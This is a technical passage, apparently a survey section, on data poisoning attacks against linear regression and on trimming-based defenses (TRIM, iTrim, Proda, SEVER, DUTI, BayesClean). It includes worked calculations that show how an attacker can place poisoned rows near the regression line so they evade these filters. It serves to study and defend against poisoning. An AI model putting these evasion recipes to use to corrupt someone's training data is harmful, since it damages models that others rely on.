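A row that TRIM discards in one round can return in the next. The aim is to find the subset $I$ of $n$ rows, and the parameters $\theta$, that together give the lowest loss:

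$$\min_{\theta,\ I}\ L(D_I,\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |I| = n.$$

TRIM can keep poisoned rows that lie close to the line that fits the clean data, on the assumption that they do little harm. It therefore does not try to identify every poisoned row.

For OLS, this objective is called least trimmed squares, which Peter Rousseeuw introduced in 1984. According to *Least trimmed squares regression with missing values and cellwise outliers* (2026), a typical choice is to keep 75% of the rows, so that the fit can withstand up to 25% outliers. Like TRIM, the usual algorithm alternates between choosing rows and updating coefficients. Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge that they drew on robust statistics. They extended trimming to models with a penalty, such as ridge regression and LASSO, and tested it against deliberate attacks.

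TRIM, as published, uses a single random start, which is an important difference from fast-LTS, a 2002 version of least trimmed squares. *A Fast Algorithm for S-Regression Estimates* describes fast-LTS as applying the same kind of improvement step as TRIM to many candidate fits, each from a different random subsample.

The six rows show why the start matters. Suppose the defender correctly tells TRIM to keep five. The table gives the size of each row's residual under three fits:

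| Feature of the row | Fit to all six rows | Fit to the five honest rows | Fit to 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.84 | 0 | 1.46 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 1.32 | 0 | 1.78 |
| 4 | 2.37 | 0 | 2.87 |
| 10 (poisoned) | 1.32 | 10 | 0.64 |

If TRIM starts from the five honest rows, the poisoned row has by far the largest residual, so TRIM continues to exclude it. If TRIM starts from the rows at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, the honest row at 4 has the largest residual. TRIM then keeps the same five rows, including the poisoned one, gets the same loss and stops with a slope of about 1.08.

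TRIM can start from any of six subsets of five rows, and only one leads to the flat line. Four lead to the subset that excludes the row at 4. The last excludes the row at 0, and TRIM keeps that subset, with a slope of 1.2. A single random start therefore fails five times in six. When TRIM settles on the rows at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, its MSE on the honest rows is 2.84, compared with 2.29 for the undefended fit to all six rows.

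Running TRIM from several starts and keeping the result with the lowest loss would solve this particular problem, because the honest subset has a loss of zero and the subset 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 has a loss of 1.27. Smaller starting subsets also help, since two-thirds of random pairs contain only honest points.

Looking at the features also helps. *RobPy* (Leyder, Raymaekers and colleagues, 2024) implements fast-LTS in Python and plots each row's residual against a robust measure of how far its features lie from the rest. The row at 10 would stand out on such a plot even with a small residual.

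### What the two theorems guarantee

The first theorem shows that TRIM stops after a finite number of rounds. Choosing the rows with the smallest residuals cannot raise the loss, and neither can refitting the model to them. The loss therefore falls in every round until the last, and it can fall only finitely many times because there are finitely many subsets of $n$ rows.

This guarantee is weak because the number of subsets is enormous, about $10^{80}$ for 300 honest and 75 poisoned rows. Jagielski and colleagues never saw TRIM take more than a few dozen rounds, but it can stop quickly without finding the best subset. *A Fast Algorithm for Robust Regression with Penalised Trimmed Squares* (2009) notes that finding the exact least trimmed squares solution takes an exponential number of steps in general, although faster exact methods exist for a single feature.

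The second theorem limits the error. Write $a = p/n$ for the ratio of poisoned to honest rows, $\theta^\star$ for the parameters trained on the honest rows alone, and $\hat\theta$ for the parameters at the global optimum of TRIM's objective. If $a<1$, there is a set $D'$ of $(1-a)n$ honest rows for which

$$\text{MSE}(D',\hat\theta)\ \le\ \frac{1}{1-a}\,L(D_{\text{tr}},\theta^\star).$$

The proof starts with the full set of honest rows, which is one of the subsets TRIM could choose. The best subset therefore has a loss no higher than $L(D_{\text{tr}},\theta^\star)$. It contains at most $an$ poisoned rows, so at least $(1-a)n$ of its rows are honest. The squared residuals of those honest rows add up to at most the total for the whole subset. Dividing this sum by $(1-a)n$ instead of $n$ gives the factor $1/(1-a)$.

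The theorem's main attraction is that it holds however the attacker chose the poison. At $a = 0.2$ the factor is 1.25, the figure Jagielski and colleagues emphasize. Their largest attacks used a poisoning rate of 20%, which gives $a = 0.25$ and a factor of 1.33.

TRIM may not reach the global optimum, and the bound can fail when it doesn't. In the six-row example, $a$ is 0.2 and the honest loss is zero, so by the theorem the best fit must pass exactly through four honest rows. The flat line does, but the fit to 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 has an MSE of 1.49 even on the four honest rows it fits best.

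The bound also leaves out a share $a$ of the honest rows. Jagielski and colleagues argue that this hardly matters when $a$ is small, because all the honest rows come from the same distribution. But the omitted rows are not a random sample, and they may be the ones that contradict the poison.

Suppose eight honest rows have a feature of 0 and a response of 0, and two have a feature of 1 and responses of 0.1 and −0.1. The honest fit is flat, with an MSE of 0.002. The attacker adds two rows with a feature of 1 and a response of 1, and TRIM keeps ten of the twelve. Its training error is lowest when it keeps the two poisoned rows and discards the two honest rows with a feature of 1, because a line with a slope of 1 then fits perfectly. This global optimum satisfies the theorem, yet its MSE on all ten honest rows is 0.202, about a hundred times that of the honest fit.

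The attacker needed only to add as many false rows as there were honest rows in a small group, and to make the false ones more consistent. Real tables contain such groups. The warfarin data has columns for genotypes, and if few patients carry a particular genotype, a handful of false records might determine its coefficient. Restarts would not help, because the poisoned fit has the lowest loss. A certificate would give a stronger guarantee, because it limits how far an individual prediction can move.

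### The 2018 results

TRIM performed far better in tests than its theoretical guarantee. For ridge regression and LASSO on all three datasets, its MSE was no more than 1% above that of the unpoisoned model. For LASSO on the house data it was 6.42% lower, perhaps because TRIM also dropped some unpoisoned rows that fit poorly. Jagielski and colleagues report that TRIM's MSE was lower than Huber regression's by a factor of 1,295, RANSAC's by 75 and RONI's by 71. These seem to be the largest gaps they found, since the gap with RANSAC was below a factor of 5 for ridge regression on the house data.

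TRIM was also the fastest defense. It took about 0.02 seconds on the house data, compared with 0.33 for RANSAC, 7.86 for Huber regression and 15.69 for RONI.

It is not obvious why a single random start worked so well, because a random subset contains about the same share of poison as the whole table, so TRIM's first fit should be nearly as bad as a fit with no defense. Whether TRIM recovers depends on whether the poisoned rows still have the largest residuals under that bad fit.

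The OptP rows probably did. In the earlier example, the honest rows had features of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and responses equal to half the feature, and boundary flipping produced a poisoned row at (0.6, 1). Because that row's feature lies in the middle of the honest ones, the row can raise the fitted line but cannot bring the line all the way up to its own response. TRIM removes the row whichever subset it starts from.

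A poisoned row at (1, 1) harms an undefended model less, giving an MSE of 0.0155 instead of 0.0217, but it has more leverage. If TRIM happens to start without the honest row at 0.8, it keeps the poisoned row, and the MSE doubles to 0.031. The row that most damages an undefended model may therefore be a poor choice against TRIM, and the OptP attack did not account for the defense. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues later defeated TRIM with rows designed to be less conspicuous.

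TRIM had another advantage in these tests because it received the exact number of poisoned rows, which a real defender would have to guess.

### Searching for the poisoning rate

Müller and colleagues' main objection was that TRIM depends on a guess at the poisoning rate. A defender doesn't know the rate, or even whether the data is poisoned, so a defense should work without a correct guess and leave a clean dataset undamaged. To test how much the guess matters, they poisoned the three datasets from the 2018 tests at a rate of 4% and ran TRIM with assumed rates from 0 to 10%. TRIM left poisoned rows in the data when the assumed rate was too low, and discarded clean rows that the model could have learned from when it was too high. Both mistakes raised the error on separate test data.

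The defender can't choose such a setting in the usual way, by trying several values and comparing the errors on held-out data, because the held-out rows may be poisoned too.

Their defense, iTrim, uses the training loss instead. It runs TRIM with a series of increasing assumed rates, starting from zero. The loss drops sharply while each increase removes poisoned rows with very large residuals, then barely changes once only clean rows remain. iTrim picks the first rate whose loss differs from the previous rate's loss by less than a threshold, which Müller and colleagues set at 0.001 for data scaled to between 0 and 1. They report that thresholds from 0.0001 to 0.05 performed comparably.

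As published, this rule tends to overestimate the poisoning rate. With the settings in the main test, the candidate rates are 0, 2.8%, 5.6%, 8.4%, 11.2% and 14%. If the true rate is 4%, the loss should fall at 2.8% and again at 5.6%, by which point the poison is gone. The first small change in loss comes at 8.4%, so iTrim would choose roughly twice the true rate. On clean data, it would discard about 2.8% of the rows. With a finer grid, it would discard fewer clean rows but need more runs.

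The tests covered 26 datasets, each with at least 1,000 rows, and seven types of model, three of them nonlinear. For each dataset, Müller and colleagues gave a quarter of the rows to the attacker as substitute data and split the rest between training and testing. They used their Flip attack to add poison at rates from 0 to 10%. At 4%, the MSE of most models doubled.

Huber regression, which did worse than no defense in 2018, was an exception. On the warfarin data with 2% poison, its average absolute error rose only from 8.40 to 8.46, while that of ridge regression rose from 8.49 to 10.99. Huber regression probably did better this time because Flip leaves the features of its rows unchanged, so the rows have large residuals but no unusual leverage, which Huber regression can handle. There were also far fewer poisoned rows than in 2018.

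To compare the defenses, the team told TRIM to assume a rate of 14% and gave iTrim the same figure as its upper limit. iTrim had the lower test error in almost every case. The gap was widest when the true rate was well below 14%, and narrowed as it rose. On the warfarin data, the results were close to a full recovery:

| Warfarin data | Median average absolute error across seven models |
|---|---|
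| Clean | 8.49 |
| 2% poison, no defense | 11.07 |
| 2% poison, iTrim | 8.51 |

The median number of patients whose predicted dose was within 20% of the correct one also returned to its unpoisoned level. The worst result was for support vector regression, whose error remained 3% above its clean level. iTrim took 1.6 minutes per run on average, which is short compared with the months spent collecting a dataset.

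These results are good, but Flip is easy to defend against. It moves each response as far as it can, so removing its rows produces an obvious drop in the loss. If a step of 2.8% removes rows with residuals of size $r$, the MSE falls by roughly $0.028r^2$. This is below the threshold of 0.001 when $r$ is less than about 0.19, or a fifth of the whole range. An attacker who kept the residuals smaller than that could keep the drop below the threshold, and iTrim would stop at its lowest nonzero rate.

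### Proda

Wen and colleagues took a different approach to the problem of bad starts. Their defense, Proda, draws many small groups of rows, so that at least one group is very likely to contain no poison. It then follows each group through a single round of trimming:

1. Fit a model to the group.
2. Find the $n$ rows in the whole table that lie closest to that fit.
3. Refit the model to those $n$ rows and record the MSE.

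Proda keeps the set of $n$ rows with the lowest MSE. If the poisoning rate is $q$ and each group has $\gamma$ rows, a group is clean with probability of about $(1-q)^\gamma$. The number of groups needed to keep the chance of having no clean group down to $\varepsilon$ is

$$\beta = \frac{\ln \varepsilon}{\ln\bigl(1-(1-q)^\gamma\bigr)}.$$

Wen and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ at $10^{-5}$. For the six-row example, with groups of two, the formula gives about ten groups. A pair without the poisoned row leads directly to the flat line. The chance that ten random pairs all contain the poisoned row is about 1 in 59,000, whereas TRIM's single start failed five times in six.

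Proda still looks for the subset with the lowest error, so it fails on the twelve-row example, where that subset contains the poison. Even if one of the candidate groups is clean, Proda will reject it when a poisoned group fits better.

The number of groups, $\beta$, also rises exponentially with the group size, and a group needs more rows than there are features. At a poisoning rate of 20%, groups of 6 rows require about 38 draws, and groups of 50 require about 807,000. Wen and colleagues nevertheless describe Proda as taking logarithmic time, compared with exponential time for TRIM in the worst case. They computed running times from these counts instead of measuring them, and their figures work out at a millisecond per group, or 807 seconds for groups of 50. (The text gives a speed of 1,000 iterations per microsecond, evidently an error for 1,000 per second.) They put TRIM's average time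 on the same data at 0.021 seconds.

The loan data has 89 features after preparation, so each group would need at least 90 rows. There would be about six billion groups, which would take 70 days at the same speed. For the 275 features of the house data, the calculation would take longer than the age of the universe. Wen and colleagues say they tested the defenses on only the first 3 to 8 features of each dataset because of computational limits. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about datasets with many features, like those on which TRIM was first tested, where bad starts are also harder to avoid.

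They tested Proda mainly against their own attack, Nopt, on house, loan, warfarin and bike-sharing data. If $L$ is the sum of squared residuals, adding rows that resemble the honest ones should raise it in proportion to the number of rows. Nopt chooses poison that departs from this as far as possible, by maximizing

$$E = \left|\frac{L(D_{\text{tr}}\cup D_p)}{L(D_{\text{tr}})} - \frac{N}{n}\right|.$$

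Nopt produced higher MSEs than the 2018 attack on undefended models, but with Proda in place the difference almost disappeared. Under LASSO, the MSEs after defense differed by no more than 0.001 on any dataset. This makes sense if much of Nopt's extra error came from poisoned rows far from the regression line, which are the easiest to trim.

When the defender does not know the poisoning rate, Wen and colleagues recommend assuming 20%, which they regard as a realistic upper limit. They tested the effect of a wrong guess under LASSO with groups of 70 rows:

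| Dataset | Clean MSE | 4% poison, rate known | 4% poison, 20% assumed | 20% poison, rate known | 20% poison, 10% assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 0.030 | 0.012 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.075 |
| Loan | 0.038 | 0.029 | 0.014 | 0.028 | 0.069 |
| Warfarin | 0.036 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.104 |
| Bike sharing | 0.015 | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 | 0.068 |

If the guess at the poisoning rate is too low, poison stays in the table, and the error is more than double the clean MSE in three of the four datasets. A guess that is too high seems to improve the model in Wen and colleagues' results, whereas Müller and colleagues found that it harms the model. The two teams measured error on different data. Wen and colleagues calculated the MSE on the rows that Proda kept, and discarding the worst-fitting rows always lowers that figure, whether they are poisoned or clean. This is why Proda can appear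 to outperform a model trained on clean data, and why the bike-sharing error can fall to about $10^{-19}$, which means the remaining rows lie on a plane, apart from rounding error. Müller and colleagues used separate test data, which is the better guide to future predictions.

Robust statistics offers a partial remedy for trimming too many rows. The defender can restore every row that lies close enough to the trimmed fit and refit the model. Leyder and colleagues describe this step for a related method of estimating covariance, and practitioners almost always use it there. In regression it would recover many of the discarded honest rows, along with any poisoned rows that lie just as close to the fit.

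## Poison designed to look ordinary

TRIM did well in the 2018 tests partly because the attacker did not try to get past it. An attacker who expects a filter can choose poisoned rows that do less damage but survive it. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) presents three such attacks, which get past many common filters. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues apply the idea to regression and let the attacker choose how much damage to trade for stealth.

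### Trading damage for stealth

Their attacker wants to raise the model's error on clean validation rows and also to keep the risk of detection, $R$, low. The attacker sets a number $\omega$ between 0 and 1, the weight on damage, and solves

$$\max_{D_p}\ \omega\,L(D_{\text{val}},\theta^\star)-(1-\omega)\,R(D_p)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^\star\in\arg\min_\theta L(D_{\text{tr}}\cup D_p,\theta).$$

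With a weight of 1 this is the older attack, which ignores detection. To measure the risk, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues make two copies of the regression line fitted to clean data. One copy is higher by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the clean residuals, and the other is lower by the same amount. The risk is the MSE of the poisoned rows around the upper copy, multiplied by their MSE around the lower one:

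$$R(D_p)=L(D_p,\theta_+)\,L(D_p,\theta_-).$$

For a single row at a distance $r$ from the clean line, this comes to

$$R=(r-\sigma)^2(r+\sigma)^2=(r^2-\sigma^2)^2.$$

The risk is zero when the row lies exactly one standard deviation from the clean line. It is $\sigma^4$ on the line, $9\sigma^4$ at two standard deviations and $225\sigma^4$ at four. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues describe the product as penalizing rows near the limits of this band, but their formula gives the lowest risk there. A simpler measure, the MSE around the clean line, would pull every poisoned row onto that line, where it could not change the fit.

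When there are several rows, the risk is zero only if they all lie $\sigma$ above the line or all lie $\sigma$ below it. If half lie $\sigma$ above and half $\sigma$ below, the risk is $4\sigma^4$, even though a defender who checks rows one at a time would find them just as ordinary. The formula is therefore only a rough proxy for detection, but it favors rows that all pull the fitted line in the same direction.

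The damage is a squared error and the risk is a product of two squared errors, so their sizes can be very different. Recording house prices in dollars instead of thousands of dollars would multiply the damage by a million and the risk by a trillion, so the same weight would give a very different attack. Scaling the data removes the problem of units, but one goal can still outweigh the other. In a synthetic example without normalization, the poisoned rows were outliers at a weight of 1 but already inliers at 0.6, because the risk dominated.

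Carnerero-Cano and colleagues therefore run the attack once with a weight of 1, record the highest risk of any batch of rows, and divide the risk by that value from then on. They divide the damage by the validation error of the model trained on the previous batches, so this term measures the proportional harm added by each new batch. With both terms normalized, the rows moved gradually from outliers to inliers as the weight fell.

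The search uses gradients, like the 2018 attacks. It runs a few dozen training steps and differentiates backward through them instead of solving a linear system for the effect of each row. This approach also works for neural networks. Each batch of poisoned rows starts as copies of clean rows and replaces clean rows in the table, so the training set stays the same size.

### Why many small changes can work better

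Suppose the poisoned rows have the same mix of features as the honest ones, and all lie a distance $r$ above the clean line. If the poisoning rate is $q$, they raise the whole fit by $qr$. An attacker can therefore get the same shift from a few distant rows or from many close ones. The table compares two such attacks on a large dataset whose clean residuals follow a normal distribution, with TRIM told the true poisoning rate:

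| | 5% of rows, each $4\sigma$ above the line | 20% of rows, each $\sigma$ above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Shift with no defense | $0.20\sigma$ | $0.20\sigma$ |
| Honest rows at least as far from the clean line | about 1 in 16,000 | about 1 in 3 |
| Shift after TRIM | almost 0 | $0.44\sigma$ |

TRIM removes the distant poisoned rows but more than doubles the harm from the close ones. The poisoned fit has moved up, so most of the largest residuals belong to clean rows well below it. Discarding those rows raises the fit further, which leaves more clean rows with large residuals. Starting TRIM from the clean line would not help, because a quarter of the clean rows lie more than $1.15\sigma$ from that line, and TRIM would discard them before any poison.

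Rows close to the line are the better choice only if the attacker can supply enough of them, as with the fleets of identical sensors that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues have in mind. An extreme reading from any one of those sensors might also prompt an investigation. An attacker with few rows has to place them farther from the line. An average contributor to the warfarin data, with 1.7% of the rows, would have to place them about $12\sigma$ away to shift the fit by $0.2\sigma$.

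If 100 compromised meters from one manufacturer all read high by $\sigma$, their average is ten standard errors above the expected value, even though no single meter looks odd. A defender who knows which supplier each row came from could probably find this kind of poison by comparing suppliers. The defenses discussed here do not use supplier information unless the defender includes it as a feature.

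### SEVER

Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, look for rows that pull the model in a common direction. For squared error, a row's gradient is proportional to its residual multiplied by its features. It measures how strongly, and in which direction, the row pulls on the coefficients. SEVER works as follows:

1. Fit the model to all the rows.
2. Calculate each row's gradient and subtract the average gradient.
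3. Find the single direction in which the gradients vary most.
4. Score each row by the square of its gradient along that direction, remove the rows with the highest scores, and repeat.

A row with an ordinary residual can still get a high score if many other rows pull the fit in the same direction. This matters most when there are many features, because clean rows then pull in many different directions.

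At least eight years ago, Diakonikolas and colleagues tested SEVER on a drug-discovery dataset with 3,084 training rows and 410 features. They designed poison whose features and responses cancel the correlation in the honest data, so that ridge regression predicts zero for everything. The model's MSE was 1.23 with no poison. With poisoned rows equal to 10% of the data, it was 1.42 under SEVER and between 1.51 and 2.33 under the alternatives, which included discarding the rows with the largest losses. Most of the alternatives did worse than removing nothing, because they mainly removed good rows, which gave the poison more weight.

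SEVER guarantees that the error in the coefficients stays on the order of $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ for a poisoned share $\varepsilon$, however many features there are. For linear regression with $d$ features, however, the theorem assumes on the order of $d^5/\varepsilon^2$ rows. With 13 features and 10% poison, that is about 37 million rows, ignoring constant factors, so the guarantee has little bearing on tables with a few thousand rows.

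SEVER works only when the poison is concentrated somewhere in the feature space, so it cannot help against the close rows in the example above. If the features are uncorrelated and on the same scale, the gradients vary by the same amount in every direction, and no direction stands out.

### DUTI and a small trusted dataset

If the poisoned rows are numerous and consistent, a defender may not be able to tell from the table alone which rows are false. Checking a few rows by hand provides outside information. *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items* (Zhang, Zhu and Wright, 2018) uses these trusted rows to find errors in a much larger table. Its method, DUTI, searches for the smallest changes to the training responses that would make the retrained model agree with the trusted rows.

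This is a bilevel problem like the attacker's, except that the defender chooses the changes. Write $\delta_i$ for the change to response $y_i$, $f$ for the model retrained on the changed responses, and $(\tilde x_j,\tilde y_j)$ for the $m$ trusted rows. DUTI minimizes

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}c_j\bigl(\tilde y_j-f(\tilde x_j)\bigr)^2+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(y_i+\delta_i-f(x_i)\bigr)^2+\frac{\gamma}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\delta_i|.$$

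The first term is the error on the trusted rows, weighted by the confidence $c_j$ in each. The second keeps the changed responses consistent with the model. The third penalizes changes and, like the LASSO penalty, sets many of them to exactly zero. DUTI starts with a $\gamma$ just small enough to allow a change, then keeps halving it until it has flagged more rows than an expert has time to check.

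In one demonstration, Zhang and colleagues drew 100 rows from a noisy sine wave and inverted its second peak, which made 24 responses wrong. They supplied only three trusted rows, all near one side of the inverted peak. The first 25 rows that DUTI flagged covered the whole inverted peak, and its suggested corrections closely followed the original wave. Two simpler methods flagged only rows near the trusted ones and missed half the errors.

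Zhang and colleagues point out that a model can disagree with trusted rows even when its training data is correct. This can happen when a straight line is fitted to a curved relationship, when the trusted rows come from a region with little training data, or when the model has fitted noise. As published, DUTI changes only responses, so it cannot directly repair a false feature.

Small shifts are also hard to detect with a small trusted set. The average residual of $m$ trusted rows has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt m$, so a defender would need about 100 trusted rows to detect a shift of $0.2\sigma$ at two standard errors.

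### The 2026 tests

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues attacked linear regression on four datasets: loan interest rates, heart disease, Boston house prices and the energy use of household appliances.

| Dataset | Training rows | Features | Trusted rows for DUTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | 3,361 | 88 | 101 |
| Heart disease | 1,599 | 28 | 48 |
| Boston housing | 253 | 13 | 8 |
| Appliances | 9,868 | 16 | 296 |

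They also attacked neural networks with two small hidden layers on the loan and heart disease data. They raised the poisoning rate from 0 to 45% in steps of about 7.5 percentage points and averaged the results over ten random splits of each dataset. They first tested three defenses: TRIM, which keeps the rows with the smallest residuals; Huber regression, which limits the pull of large residuals; and SEVER. In a second round they dropped Huber regression and added DUTI and Proda, which trims from many small random groups.

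The figure reported for each defense is the percentage by which it reduced the test error, compared with a model trained on the same poisoned data with no defense. A negative figure means that the defense increased the error.

For the most cautious attack, which put a weight of 0.1 on damage, the figure was negative for most defenses. Even at a weight of 1, where the attacker made no effort to hide, some defenses helped only at low poisoning rates, for example below 15%, and did harm at higher ones. Huber regression did badly at every weight on all the datasets except appliances. Most defenses also fell short against stealthy attacks on neural networks, which had higher error than linear regression when undefended.

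The settings probably make some of the defenses look worse than they should. TRIM, SEVER and Proda need an assumed number of poisoned rows, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues had them reject 40% of the table because the poisoning rate went up to 45%. Such a defense discards at least a third of the honest rows when the rate is 7.5%. In the example with 20% of the rows $\sigma$ above the line, TRIM leaves a shift of $0.44\sigma$ if it rejects 20% of the rows and $0.70\sigma$ if it rejects 40%. Rejecting 40% of the table also cannot remove all of the poison when the rate is 45%.

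Proda was also at a disadvantage because Carnerero-Cano and colleagues set its groups at five rows to save time. Even the Boston data has 13 features, and five rows cannot determine 13 coefficients, so their results are weak evidence of how Proda would do with groups of a suitable size.

They also trained every model without a penalty on large coefficients, because the penalty that worked best in cross-validation on clean data was very small. In *Indiscriminate data poisoning against supervised learning*, Carnerero Cano (2024) found that such penalties help protect classifiers when the defender sets their strength using trusted data. A defender with trusted rows might get some of the same benefit in regression.

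DUTI did well on three of the datasets and poorly on Boston housing, where it had eight trusted rows for 13 features. The three good results may overstate how well it works, because the trusted rows came from the validation set, and the attacker chose the poison to raise the error on that same set. The trusted rows were therefore likely to show the poison's effects.

A negative figure also does not mean that a defender should stop filtering. The undefended error was lowest against the stealthiest attacks, so a defense could look bad there by making a fairly good model somewhat worse. Without the filter, an attacker could return to extreme rows, which do more damage. The relative figures are not enough to decide whether to filter, because that requires comparing the worst error with and without the filter, over all the attacks that a capable attacker might use.

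### When honest rows fit worse than the poison

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also ran TRIM on a synthetic dataset and gave it the exact number of poisoned rows. The clean rows had one feature, spread evenly between −5 and 5, and responses of 0.8 times the feature plus noise with a standard deviation of 1.2. At a poisoning rate of 20%, TRIM removed the poison, but above roughly 24% it missed some.

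Their explanation amounts to large-scale masking. Carnerero Cano defines "poisonability" as the number of poisoned rows at which the poisoned model has the same mean error on honest rows as on poisoned ones.

The simple case of rows at a distance $r$ above the line, with the same mix of features as the honest rows, shows how this works. The poisoned rows lie $(1-q)r$ from the new fit, while the honest rows have a mean squared residual of $\sigma^2+q^2r^2$. The two groups have equal mean squared errors when

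$$q=\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{\sigma^2}{r^2}\right).$$

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the honest noise. Poisoned rows $4\sigma$ from the true line fit the trained model better than the average honest row once they make up about 47% of the training data. For rows $2\sigma$ away, the threshold is 37.5%. Rows within $\sigma$ of the line fit better at any poisoning rate, so they are hard to detect from their residuals.

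Leverage lowers the threshold. If the honest features are spread evenly over a range and all the poisoned rows sit at one end of it, the average errors of the honest and poisoned rows become equal at a poisoning rate of one third or less, however far the poisoned responses are from the line. At a distance of about $2.9\sigma$, the threshold is 24%. TRIM ranks individual rows instead of comparing averages, so it may not fail at exactly 24%, but a failure near that rate is consistent with this calculation. A better estimate of the poisoning rate would not prevent the failure.

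### BayesClean

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose a defense, BayesClean, that requires neither an estimate of the poisoning rate nor trusted rows. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives a probability distribution for the response at each input instead of a single prediction. The variance of this distribution is

$$s^2(x)=v+x^\top\Sigma x,$$

where $v$ is the estimated variance of the noise and $\Sigma$ describes the uncertainty about the coefficients. The second term shrinks as the table grows. The first depends on how widely the rows scatter around the fit, so poison that lies far from the honest rows makes it larger.

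BayesClean accepts a row if its response lies within $0.5s$ of the mean prediction, flags it for inspection between $0.5s$ and $1.5s$, and rejects it beyond that. (The printed rule instead compares the absolute values of the response and the limit, probably by mistake, since the text describes a band around the prediction.) In the experiments, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also rejected the flagged rows. On clean data with normal residuals, this discards about 62% of the rows, more than any of the other defenses discards.

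BayesClean did better than most of the other defenses at poisoning rates above 20 to 30%, including against stealthy attacks. Its benefit was steadier and sometimes grew with the amount of poison. It only matched the others against non-stealthy attacks at low rates. DUTI also did well at high rates, helped by its trusted rows. BayesClean was competitive in most cases on neural networks, although defenses generally helped less there.

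The widening band does not fully explain these results. In the simple example, the variance around the poisoned fit is

$$v=(1-q)\sigma^2+q(1-q)r^2.$$

With 20% of the rows at $4\sigma$, the band becomes about 1.8 times as wide as it would be on clean data. With 20% at $\sigma$, it becomes about 2% narrower. BayesClean still rejects those rows because its limit of $0.5s$ is so strict. But the honest rows it keeps are the ones closest to the poisoned fit, so the line barely moves back:

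| Defense against 20% of rows at $\sigma$ | Remaining shift |
|---|---|
| None | $0.20\sigma$ |
| TRIM, rejecting 20% | $0.44\sigma$ |
| BayesClean, rejecting flagged rows | $0.18\sigma$ |
| BayesClean, keeping flagged rows | $0.30\sigma$ |

Here BayesClean avoids the harm that TRIM causes but repairs almost none of the original damage. If an expert reviewed the flagged rows and found nothing wrong with them, the result would be worse than having no defense.

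The attack in the 2026 tests was not designed to get past BayesClean. Its risk term uses fixed distances from the clean line, whatever defense the victim has. An attacker who knew BayesClean's rule could move the same 20% of rows closer to that line, from $\sigma$ to $0.57\sigma$. Those rows would shift an undefended fit by only $0.11\sigma$. But BayesClean would accept all of them and discard most of the unpoisoned rows, which would increase the shift to $0.30\sigma$.

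## How far a few rows can move a regression

A defender needs a proof to show that no attack can do more than a certain amount of harm, and the proof must start from assumed limits on what the attacker can do.

### The breakdown point

Without any restriction, one row is enough to ruin a least-squares fit. Take a model with one feature and no constant. Let $\theta_0$ be its coefficient on the honest rows, and $B$ the sum of their squared features. Adding a row $(x_c, y_c)$ changes the coefficient to

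$$\theta = \theta_0 + \frac{x_c\,(y_c-\theta_0 x_c)}{B+x_c^2}.$$

The attacker can push $\theta$ as far as they like by raising $y_c$. Statisticians measure this weakness with the breakdown point, the smallest share of the data an attacker must control to move an estimate arbitrarily far. For OLS it is effectively zero. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) point out in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* that the mean is just as weak, while the median has a breakdown point of 50%, the highest possible.

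This is why papers on poisoning limit the attacker's values. If $x_c$, $y_c$ and $\theta_0$ all lie between 0 and 1, the numerator can't exceed 1. With 1,000 honest rows whose feature values are spread evenly over that range, $B$ is about 333, so one row moves the coefficient by at most 0.003.

An estimator with a high breakdown point keeps a finite error even when a large share of the rows is corrupted, but the breakdown point doesn't measure how large that error can be. For example, the median of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 is 4, but an attacker who replaces the 2 and the 3 with huge numbers raises it to 6.

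### Audits that remove rows

In a robustness audit, an analyst looks for the smallest number of rows whose removal would reverse the sign of a coefficient. Economists care about this because a conclusion, such as that a policy raised incomes, often depends on the sign. Broderick, Giordano and Meager introduced this kind of audit in 2020, with an algorithm called AMIP. They found that removing less than 1% of the rows, and sometimes a single row, could change the main conclusions of several prominent studies, according to *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Freund and Hopkins, 2023).

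In the model with one feature, removing a set $T$ of rows lowers the coefficient by

$$\theta-\theta_{\text{after}} = \frac{\sum_{i\in T} x_i r_i}{B-\sum_{i\in T}x_i^2},$$

where $r_i$ is the residual of row $i$ in the original fit and $B$ now covers the whole table. AMIP ignores the change in the denominator. It ranks the rows by $x_i r_i$ and removes them from the top until the sign changes. A later greedy version recalculates the ranking after each removal.

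Both methods can miss rows that matter only as a group. For example, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions*, used the Boston housing data to predict house values from the crime rate and the share of land zoned for large lots. The greedy method removed 90% of the rows before the effect of zoning disappeared, but removing a particular 27% was enough. Those rows were the only districts with any such zoning, so the effect can't be estimated without them. They also proved that removing fewer than 8% of the rows would not be enough.

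The minimum number of rows needed to reverse a coefficient's sign is hard to establish. Any set of rows that reverses the sign gives an upper bound, but a smaller set might exist. Freund and Hopkins found published studies that had treated AMIP's upper bound as a lower bound. One study of incarceration in the American South, with 504 rows, reported that reversing its result would take at least 19% of the data. Using a general-purpose optimization solver, Freund and Hopkins found that less than 6% was enough.

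An auditor can solve one common case exactly. If the only feature records whether someone received a treatment, the coefficient is the difference between the two groups' average responses. To lower it as far as possible, the auditor removes the highest responses from the treated group and the lowest from the untreated group. A computer can try every split of the removals between the two groups to find the best one.

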